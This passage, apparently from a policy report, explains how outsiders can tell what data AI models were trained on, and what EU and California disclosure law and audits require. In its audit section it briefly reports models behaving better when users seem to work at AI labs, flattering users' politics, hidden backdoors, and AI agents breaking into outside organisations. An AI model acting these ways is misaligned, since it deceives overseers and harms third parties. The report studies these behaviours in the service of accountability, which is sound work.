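Another study also found it hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, using seen and unseen texts matched for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68. One of the two methods that reached it was among the oldest and simplest, which compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Exercises from curated mathematics datasets were the exception, with AUCs close to 1 on the largest model. When the texts were not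 matched, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, in either direction.

### Many documents together

An author usually cares about all her books rather than one paragraph, which makes detection much easier because the test can average over many pairs. In the OLMo experiment, the noise in a single pair was about 0.031, larger than the effect of 0.022. Averaging over 13 pairs divides the noise by √13, to about 0.009. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The number rises to 14 with a reference model trained from the published recipe, and to 87 with only the checkpoint from before the middle stage.

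Testing a whole collection is called *dataset inference*. In the version by Maini and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. The author supplies the suspect texts and some comparable writing that she never published, such as drafts.
2. A neutral arbiter runs many membership tests on half of each set, and fits a formula that gives more weight to the tests that best separate the two.
3. The arbiter applies the formula to the other halves.
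4. If the suspect texts score significantly more like training data than the drafts do, the arbiter concludes that the model trained on them.

In tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, the method detected training on every part of that data using 1,000 passages per set. It gave no false positives when comparing two sets if neither had been used in training.

The arbiter needs to see the model's loss, which many commercial services hide. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a version that uses only the text a model produces. In the paper's harder tests, this version wrongly reported training in 2 of 20 cases on one dataset and 3 of 20 on another.

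### Can anyone know the false-positive rate?

The reliability of dataset inference depends on the drafts an author supplies for comparison. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned a model on one blogger's posts, then tested it on other posts of hers that it had not seen. The comparison texts were also hers, and the researchers had divided the posts at random. Dataset inference still wrongly reported training in all five versions of the experiment, each time with a p-value of 0.002 or less, because the posts differed in subject. An author could exploit this error by deliberately choosing unsuitable drafts.

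Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders can't measure how often a test would wrongly indicate that a closed model was trained on a text. They would have to train the same model without the disputed text and run the test on it, which they can't do. Comparing the published text with other texts isn't an adequate substitute, even if the author has perfectly comparable unpublished drafts, because publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model that had never trained on her books would still predict them better with that name than with any other on the list, because it had trained on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia.

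In the OLMo experiment, research papers that were in neither run became more predictable by 0.042 per token because the altered run had trained on other research papers. This side effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test gave a false positive more than 99.9% of the time, and a larger collection would not have helped.

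An accused developer could discredit the auditor in court by showing how often a membership inference test flags examples that resemble the training data but were not in it. Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagined such a case in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*.

Zhao and colleagues respond by generating substitutes for the missing drafts. They train a program to continue the author's texts in her style, then train two classifiers to distinguish her real writing from the imitations. One classifier uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's scores. If the second does better, the scores must contain information that the text does not, which they take as evidence that the model was trained on her writing. They report few false positives. But a model trained only on quotations and reviews of a famous book might also score the real text better than an imitation,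 so the method probably works best for obscure authors.

### Planted markers

Zhang and colleagues prefer tests in which the author creates the randomness herself. Before publishing an article, she draws one code at random from a list of 1,000 and hides it in the page, where crawlers will find it but readers won't. Later she measures the model's loss on all 1,000 codes and ranks them. If the model never saw the code, its ranking has nothing to do with her draw, so the chance that her code is among the top *k* of *N* is at most

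false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

For the top 10 of 1,000, this is 1%. She doesn't need to retrain the model or know anything about the training data, but she has to fix the list and the value of *k* in advance, preferably in front of a witness.

She could also use a *watermark*. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a program nudges her text towards the green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text also tends to use more green words, which a tester can count in its output. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected the signal with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

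Neither method helps with books already on the web. Developers may also strip hidden text from pages, and a code that appears only once in the training data has little effect on the model. Repeating the code across many pages makes it easier to detect, but also easier for a filter to remove as duplicate text.

For older work, the soundest evidence is *extraction*, which means getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. A model is very unlikely to produce 50 unusual tokens in the right order by chance. But failing to extract a text is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 713 correctly identified training texts among their top 1,000 and estimated that extracting even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts.

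### Tracing outputs to open data

Some developers publish all their training data, including Ai2 and the K2 team. For Ai2's OLMo models, anyone can use OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the source documents. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents it as the first system to do this in real time for trillions of tokens. It works roughly as follows:

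1. In advance, a program sorts every position in the training data by the text that begins there, as if making a dictionary of all possible passages. This sorted list is a *suffix array*.
2. When the model answers, the tool takes the text from the start of each word onwards and looks up where it would belong in the list. The longest match is always next to that place.
3. It trims matches that break off in the middle of a word and drops any that lie inside a longer match.
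4. It retrieves documents that contain the remaining passages and ranks them by relevance.

Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so 42 comparisons are enough for 4 trillion tokens. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the model writes a short biography of Celine Dion. The tool finds "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988" as separate matches, which may come from different documents.

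An exact match proves that the words were in the data, but OLMoTrace's display can mislead because it merges overlapping matches. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the merged passage may never occur in the data as a whole. The tool also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on 7-token snippets, but beyond 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks.

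More importantly, a match shows that a text was present, not that it caused the output. The model might have written "Born on March 30, 1968, in" after reading any of a thousand biographies. *Influence estimates* address the causal question of how much less likely the output would be if a given document had been left out of training:

influence = log-probability of the output with the document − log-probability without it

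Directly measuring a document's effect on a model's output means retraining the model without that document. Researchers usually estimate the effect instead, from how training on the document and training on the output would each change the weights. This takes much less computation but relies on approximations that are hard to check on a large model.

Training data can influence how a model predicts a text without matching that text. Banaei and colleagues cite work by Grosse and colleagues, who found that related passages, and not only copies, make a text more likely. In Banaei and colleagues' own study, unseen research papers became more predictable even though the researchers had screened out documents sharing more than 40 consecutive words with the original training data.

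### Disputes over copyright, privacy and bias

A novelist's best evidence is a long extracted passage or a marker she planted before publication. Dataset inference is weaker evidence, but it might help persuade a court to order an inspection of the training data. If her books are in a public dataset, she still has to show that this developer used the dataset and didn't filter her books out. She can't find out whether the developer had permission by testing the model, because licensed and pirated copies contain the same text.

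A patient has more trouble finding out whether a model was trained on her medical record, because she has only one document and the model may have seen it only once. The tests would probably miss it, so a negative result should not reassure her much. If the model recites her record, that proves a leak, whatever the statistical tests show. If the dataset is public, she can find the entry and ask for its removal. LAION removed links to pictures of children after Human Rights Watch reported that they revealed private information, but the removal did not affect models already trained on them.

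Disputes over bias are usually about what caused a result, and membership tests hardly help with that. Searching an open dataset can show that a group rarely appears in it or appears mostly in insulting captions. Tracing can show where a model's phrases occur in the data, but not necessarily where its decisions come from. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's moral judgements, the matches were mostly in the reasoning around each judgement rather than the judgement itself. An outsider with access to the hiring tool that rejected the clerk could have shown that it marks applicants down for career gaps. But the line in the instruction sheet was never on the web or in the model's output, so only the vendor's records could reveal it.

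## What must developers disclose by law, and what have they disclosed?

The clerk and the novelist both need records that only a developer holds, and most developers release them only when a law or a court requires it. Orr names the European Union and California as the most notable places with laws on disclosing training data. The EU's AI Act also requires some developers to keep much more detailed records, which regulators can see but the public can't.

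The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose AI models. A system is high-risk because of what people use it for, whatever model is inside it. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks.

### Files and logs for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and sorting CVs among the high-risk uses. The tool that rejected the clerk would therefore be high-risk.

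Under Article 10 of the Act, which covers data governance, the vendor would have to keep track of where its data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what assumptions they made. It would also have to examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Under Article 11, it would have to write technical documentation before selling the tool. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the origin of the training data, how the vendor selected it, the labelling procedures, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The vendor would have to keep this documentation for ten years.

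Annex IV covers labelling procedures, so an inspector could reasonably expect to find the instruction sheet with the line about career gaps. The rules on logs are weaker. Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically while it is in use, but it lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The Act lets the vendor delete the logs after six months, unless another law requires longer. If the clerk complained after eight months, the entry with her score might be gone.

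None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

### The public summary for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models are already in force. Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation that includes the type and origin of the training data and how they obtained, selected and filtered it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation. Developers must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy on complying with copyright law, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Only the summary has to describe the training data to the public. Developers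 of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary.

These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. It can now inspect models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

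In July 2025, the Commission published a six-page template for the summary. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is meant to set a "common minimal baseline".

| Part of the template | Asks for | Doesn't ask for |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The developer, the model, the types of data and their size in broad ranges | Exact amounts |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | How much of each the developer used |
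| Private datasets | Whether the developer licensed data from rightsholders, and a general description of other private data | Names of the licensors |
| Crawled data | Names of the crawlers, the collection period and the main web domains | Individual pages or works |
| User data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services | How many people it came from |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | The data those models trained on |
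| Processing | How the developer respected opt-outs from copyright holders and removed illegal material | The filtering rules and the number of items removed |

The size ranges are very broad. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could tick the same box even if one used thousands of times as much text as the other.

A novelist would look first at the web domains a developer lists. If they include a pirate library, she has good reason to suspect that the developer copied her books. But a large developer has to list only the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them, so it may have crawled her own small website without listing it.

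The clerk would find nothing useful, because the template doesn't ask for labelling instructions or the reasons for any decision. Under the Act's preamble, the AI Office should monitor whether developers have published a summary, but should not verify the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

### Grading the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade the summaries. They divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its name and, separately, its contact details. Each check belongs to one of six aspects of quality. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade, which reflects whether readers could act on the information.

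An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, and important checks have more weight. For example, if a check with a weight of 3 scores 0.5 and one with a weight of 1 scores 1, the weighted result is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4, or 62.5%. The evaluator averages the results within each part of the document, then across the parts, and converts the final score into a letter from A+ to F. The evaluator leaves out parts that don't apply to a model but counts optional fields, to reward developers who fill them in.

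The first round, in January 2026, covered only five documents. The researchers found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. It followed the template's structure but lacked the official title, so Microsoft may not have intended it as the required summary. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

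Developers published many more summaries around the start of enforcement. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, just before fines became possible. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page, which Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin maintains, listed 80 summaries as of 2 December 2026. The lab had graded 64 of them:

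| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 46 | 26 |
| D or D+ | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Small and open developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Apertus team, got the best grades. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness, and those from Google and Mistral got a C.

The lab's August post, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), described the most common faults in the summaries. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but not which version. Each version covers a different period, so a publisher couldn't look up whether its pages were included. Some wording was also evasive. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use"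 certain measures to filter illegal content, so it's unclear whether it did.

The summaries were also hard to find. The Act requires developers to publish them in the same context as the model, but OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act. The lab found some of the others almost by accident.

The grades have their own weaknesses. Each section of the document counts equally, so the section on crawled data, which supplies most of a typical language model's training text, affects the grade no more than the section with the developer's name and address. Phi-4's document scored 100% for the usefulness of its general information and 0% for crawled data. In the first round, the second evaluator checked the first one's scores rather than grading separately, so their complete agreement is not strong evidence that the scores are reliable. More importantly, the evaluators can't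 compare a summary with the data itself, so a developer could get an A by filling in every field with false information.

### Which models have no summary?

The lab also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but didn't seem to have one. Google made 14 of them. The list includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and its searches may have missed some summaries.

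It is also unclear when a new version of a model needs its own summary. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab reasons that if Sol is a modified version of Luna, the existing summary might cover both, unless they differ enough to make Sol a separate model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If a later release used new data, readers would need an updated summary to find out.

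Outsiders can't settle these cases, because they can't see how the models are related. The AI Office can ask.

### The AI Office's first questions

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, concludes that the AI Office expects them to have their documentation ready and to have signed its voluntary code of practice or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The AI Office also launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, says the office is also investigating the public summaries.

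Some of the AI Office's requests concern safety incidents rather than training data. In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, these requests followed cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents broke into outside organisations. The office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

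### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that are available to Californians, including free ones, and applies to releases since January 2022. The developer has to post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, and update it before releasing a substantially modified version. The law names twelve topics, which PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describe:

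1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, in ranges or estimates where necessary
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
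9. how the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether it used synthetic data

California's AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft, or national defence. It doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary must be, and it sets no penalty. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects California to enforce the law through its general unfair competition law.

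OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is correspondingly general. It covers all the company's systems together and divides their data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI gives the size as trillions of tokens and, according to Popular AI, says it began collecting data around 2018. Orr objects that copyright holders can't tell from this whether OpenAI used their work.

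Other developers use similar wording. Inflection AI, for example, lists "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets" in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025). That description would fit almost any mixture of training data.

### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over its training data disclosure law on 29 December 2025 and posted a brief statement about its training data the next day. It argues that the state is taking its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids, and forcing it to speak, which violates the First. It also says the law is too vague because it doesn't define terms such as "dataset".

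On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. According to PPC Land's account of the order, xAI's trade secrets argument failed at this stage because the company had mostly offered hypotheticals. It had not claimed that its datasets were unique or that its methods of cleaning them were distinctive. The vagueness argument failed because xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

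xAI's free speech argument came closest to succeeding. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" when a government compels speech, so the state must show a compelling interest and a rule that fits it tightly. For commercial speech, the state needs only a substantial interest and a rule that is no broader than necessary. Bernal thought that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the disclosed information helps people choose between products. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this argument, but the company had to show that it was likely to win.

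xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In May it argued that mere "consumer curiosity" doesn't justify the law, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The judges heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the main questions will remain open whichever side wins it. Meanwhile, developers still have to publish their statements.

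*What data was your AI trained on?*, a Tech Policy Press article by supporters of AB 2013, warns that if xAI wins on free speech grounds, companies will be able to challenge every state law on AI transparency in the same way.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Companies can also disclose more than the law requires. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how much companies disclose in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of a study that began in 2023. ("Foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model.) They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of which concern training data. One set of these covers whether a company discloses the five largest sources of each kind of data, such as licensed or synthetic data.

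The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

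The fall from 58 to 40 partly reflects changes in the study. Wan and colleagues replaced or rewrote many of the indicators in 2025 and scored some companies for the first time. In 2024 they relied on reports from the companies, but in 2025 six of the 13 companies submitted none, so the researchers collected the information themselves. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

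New companies can't account for the whole decline. Six companies that appeared in both years (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI) lost 15.5 points on average, with Meta losing 29 and Mistral 37. However, the indicators used to score them also changed between the two years. The clearest evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing information. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

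A high score on the index doesn't mean a company meets its legal duties. IBM, for example, has four models on the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries. The index covers a company's flagship model, whereas the EU requires a summary for every general-purpose model. The index also includes topics such as energy use and usage policies. The 2025 edition, which Orr was still citing in late October 2026, came out before the AI Office could fine anyone, so it may understate what companies publish now.

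### How much detail should a summary contain?

Developers have good reason to keep some of this information secret. They spend a lot of time and money finding good data, xAI told the court, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). If a developer disclosed that it had paid for a million completed tax returns, its rivals would learn which skill it was trying to improve and where to get the data. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could help competitors.

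xAI's trade-secret argument is much weaker against a requirement to publish only a general description. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that a developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have published their California statements without apparent difficulty. But this was easy because the statements contain so little. In court, California defends the law partly by stressing that it requires only high-level descriptions. If the state demanded enough detail to help the novelist, xAI's trade-secret claim would become stronger.

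The best summaries in the EU show that a developer can fill in the template properly, but not that a leading company could do so without harming its business. The Apertus team publishes its data sources anyway, and Bria AI, which also got high grades, trains only on licensed data, so it has less to disclose. Still, trade secrets can hardly explain why a developer would omit the version of Common Crawl it used, since a rival would gain very little from knowing it. Publishers could use that information to check whether the crawl includes their pages.

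The fear of copyright lawsuits that Orr describes is probably a better explanation for such omissions. Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note, and even a developer that expects to win has to pay for its defence. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a lawyer for OpenAI urged California's lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, arguing that AI companies increasingly cooperate with copyright holders. Such cooperation helps news organisations that have a contract with OpenAI, but it doesn't help a novelist without one.

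The risk of being sued doesn't justify a vague summary, because the EU introduced the summary partly so that copyright holders could enforce their rights. A summary that leaves out whatever might support a claim fails at that purpose. California's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would have gone further than AB 2013 by letting copyright owners sue for at least $1,000 per violation if a developer didn't provide the required list of their works.

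Without such a list, copyright holders can seek the information through a lawsuit, but that is expensive and doesn't always produce a credible answer. Meta told the plaintiffs in one case that it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge called it "rather fanciful" that Meta had used only nine, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

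Researchers want the information for a different reason, to look for problems in the data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that, in a brief supporting AB 2013, AI researchers and two organisations argue that personal information, illegal material and overlap with test questions can go unnoticed in undisclosed data. Hattingh mentions the risk that somebody has planted harmful examples in the data. To investigate such problems, researchers would generally need the data or a detailed list of sources, so even a well-written summary could only tell them where to start looking.

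Not all of this information has to be public. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators could serve part of the public interest, which would suit the details most valuable to competitors. A novelist needs to know only whether her own books were used, and a developer could tell her without publishing the whole list. Neither the AI Act nor AB 2013 requires developers to publish a hash of their training data alongside the summary, although a hash would let a court check the files later and reveal practically nothing to competitors.

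## What access does an outside auditor need?

A court or regulator can make a developer open its files, and some developers let auditors in voluntarily. Either way, the auditor's findings depend on what she is allowed to see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) found that voluntary outside audits of leading models had mostly consisted of sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, and they argue that a rigorous audit needs much more access than that.

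### Four kinds of access

The table uses Casper and colleagues' categories, with examples mostly from the fictional hiring tool and the novelist's dispute.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A training fault it can reveal | A training fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Send inputs and read outputs | The model marks down people with career gaps | A backdoor that only one odd phrase triggers |
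| Internal signals ("grey-box") | Also see some values from inside the model, such as the probability of each possible next word | The model has memorised a long passage | A harmful ability that safety training hid but didn't remove |
| Full weights ("white-box") | Also see every internal value and fine-tune the model | The hidden ability, which returns after a little fine-tuning | Piracy, because pirated and licensed copies of a novel have the same effect on the weights |
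| Documents, data and staff ("outside-the-box") | Read the records, search the data and question people | An instruction to reject people with career gaps | A bias that the model picked up without anyone writing it down or noticing it in the data |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats query access as the minimum for any audit, because it produces evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and is less risky than deeper access. It also states that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, which now looks doubtful. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports an August 2026 experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce gave leading models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models' behaviour changed only slightly on average, but they tended to answer more cautiously when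 the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An auditor might therefore see a slightly better-behaved model than customers do.

Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help an auditor much, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached an answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

With the weights, an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try. She can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. For example, a model might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. Queries can only give her examples in which it doesn't, but if she can see the model's internal values, she can train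 a simple classifier to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues consider the classifier's failure stronger evidence than such examples that the model doesn't flatter users in this way.

An outside auditor doesn't need her own copy of a model's weights to test it. The developer can keep the weights on its servers and let her run any tests she likes there. Certain combinations of the model's internal values would let her reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes about particular requests.

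An outside auditor needs access to the developer's documents, data and staff to find out how it obtained and prepared its data. She also needs access to the model to find out whether a fault in the records affected the model's behaviour.

### What the auditor has to take on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. They also estimate costs, but these estimates are rough and very uncertain.

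| Level | What the auditor sees | What she has to take on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, output probabilities, a few internal documents and interviews, usually over some weeks | Most of what the company tells her, including how it trained the model | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some internal signals, samples of training logs and data, records of computing use and decisions, and staff from several departments, over months | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her | $1 million or more |
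| 3, high | All models' weights, the training data, detailed logs and internal messages about safety, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs of all infrastructure and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

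Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of current practice. Developers who give outsiders non-public access usually do so under individual contracts, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some recent assessments reached level 1 on those terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought it could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

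The auditor's level of access matters a lot to someone like the novelist. At level 1, the auditor gets a signed statement about how the company trained its model and can do little to check it. At level 2, the auditor gets part of the training data, but a folder of pirated novels could be in the rest. At level 3, the auditor can search all the training data and has a good chance of finding a major training run that the company didn't mention.

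To find such a run, the auditor has to account for how the company used its computing hardware, which is technically difficult. Level 3 also calls for cryptographic evidence of how the company trained its models. Existing methods are far from working on the largest models, so the authors' earliest date for level 3, early 2027, looks optimistic.

Level 4 is meant to withstand cheating by a determined, well-funded company. Auditors would check signed evidence from the chips and destroy a sample of them to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. They describe level 4 as infeasible today.

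If a company refuses to show something without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### Inspecting material that has to stay secret

The simplest arrangement is a reading room at the developer's office, with a computer that has no internet connection. Casper and colleagues compare this with how the International Atomic Energy Agency sends its 300 or more inspectors to nuclear sites.

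A developer can also give some auditors more access than others. Everyone on the audit team might sign a basic non-disclosure agreement, while only two members sign a stricter one and see the most sensitive files on site. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's confidential data but stay out of decisions in which they could misuse it. But a fault with causes in two places, such as a filter and a labelling rule, is easier to miss if no one on the audit team sees both.

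With a third method, the auditor never sees the data at all. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, demonstrated it with PySyft, a program from another non-profit, OpenMined:

1. The developer gives the auditor mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
2. The auditor writes a search program and tries it out on the mock data.
3. The developer reads the program, asks for changes if necessary, and runs it on the real data.
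4. The developer checks the results and releases them, or a summary of them.

EleutherAI acted as the developer, with a private collection of more than 200,000 documents. The auditor searched it for mentions of three relatively harmless biological agents, as stand-ins for dangerous ones. For the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, 79% of the documents the program flagged were relevant, and it found 79% of all the relevant ones. For influenza, only 21% of the flagged documents were relevant, and the program found 57% of all the relevant ones, probably because people write about influenza in more varied ways.

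A better search program would improve those figures, but the auditor normally can't calculate them because she can't see which documents the program missed. She has to test the program on her own data first. She also has to trust the developer to run it on the right data, a problem EleutherAI left to future work. She could check this if the developer had published a hash of its training data and the program ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

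In August 2026, Google used a TEE for tests in which the evaluators couldn't see a Gemini model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, Brundage's organisation. The method stops a developer from preparing for the test, but the evaluators had only query access and learned nothing about the model's training data.

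### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

Courts have tried out the reading room on a much larger scale. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training on its articles, and other newspapers brought similar suits. In October 2024 the newspapers and OpenAI agreed on how to inspect the training data, and a judge approved the terms in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order* (2024):

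- The newspapers' lawyers and experts work in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, or at another place OpenAI chooses. Their laptop connects only to the computer that holds the data.
- Each visitor signs a non-disclosure agreement, shows photo identification and signs a daily log. OpenAI receives new visitors' names five business days in advance.
- Visitors may not bring phones, cameras or computers. They can have their own search software installed if OpenAI approves it, normally with seven days' notice.
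- They may write down file names and statistics, such as the number of matches, but may not copy any of the data into their notes.
- If they need a passage for court, they save it in a folder called "Print Request". OpenAI then has seven business days to supply it or object, and a judge settles any dispute that remains.
- OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying. It also has to provide a private room nearby with internet access.

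Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a California court had just approved similar terms for a group of authors. Futurism describes that agreement as the first time OpenAI let outsiders see its training data.

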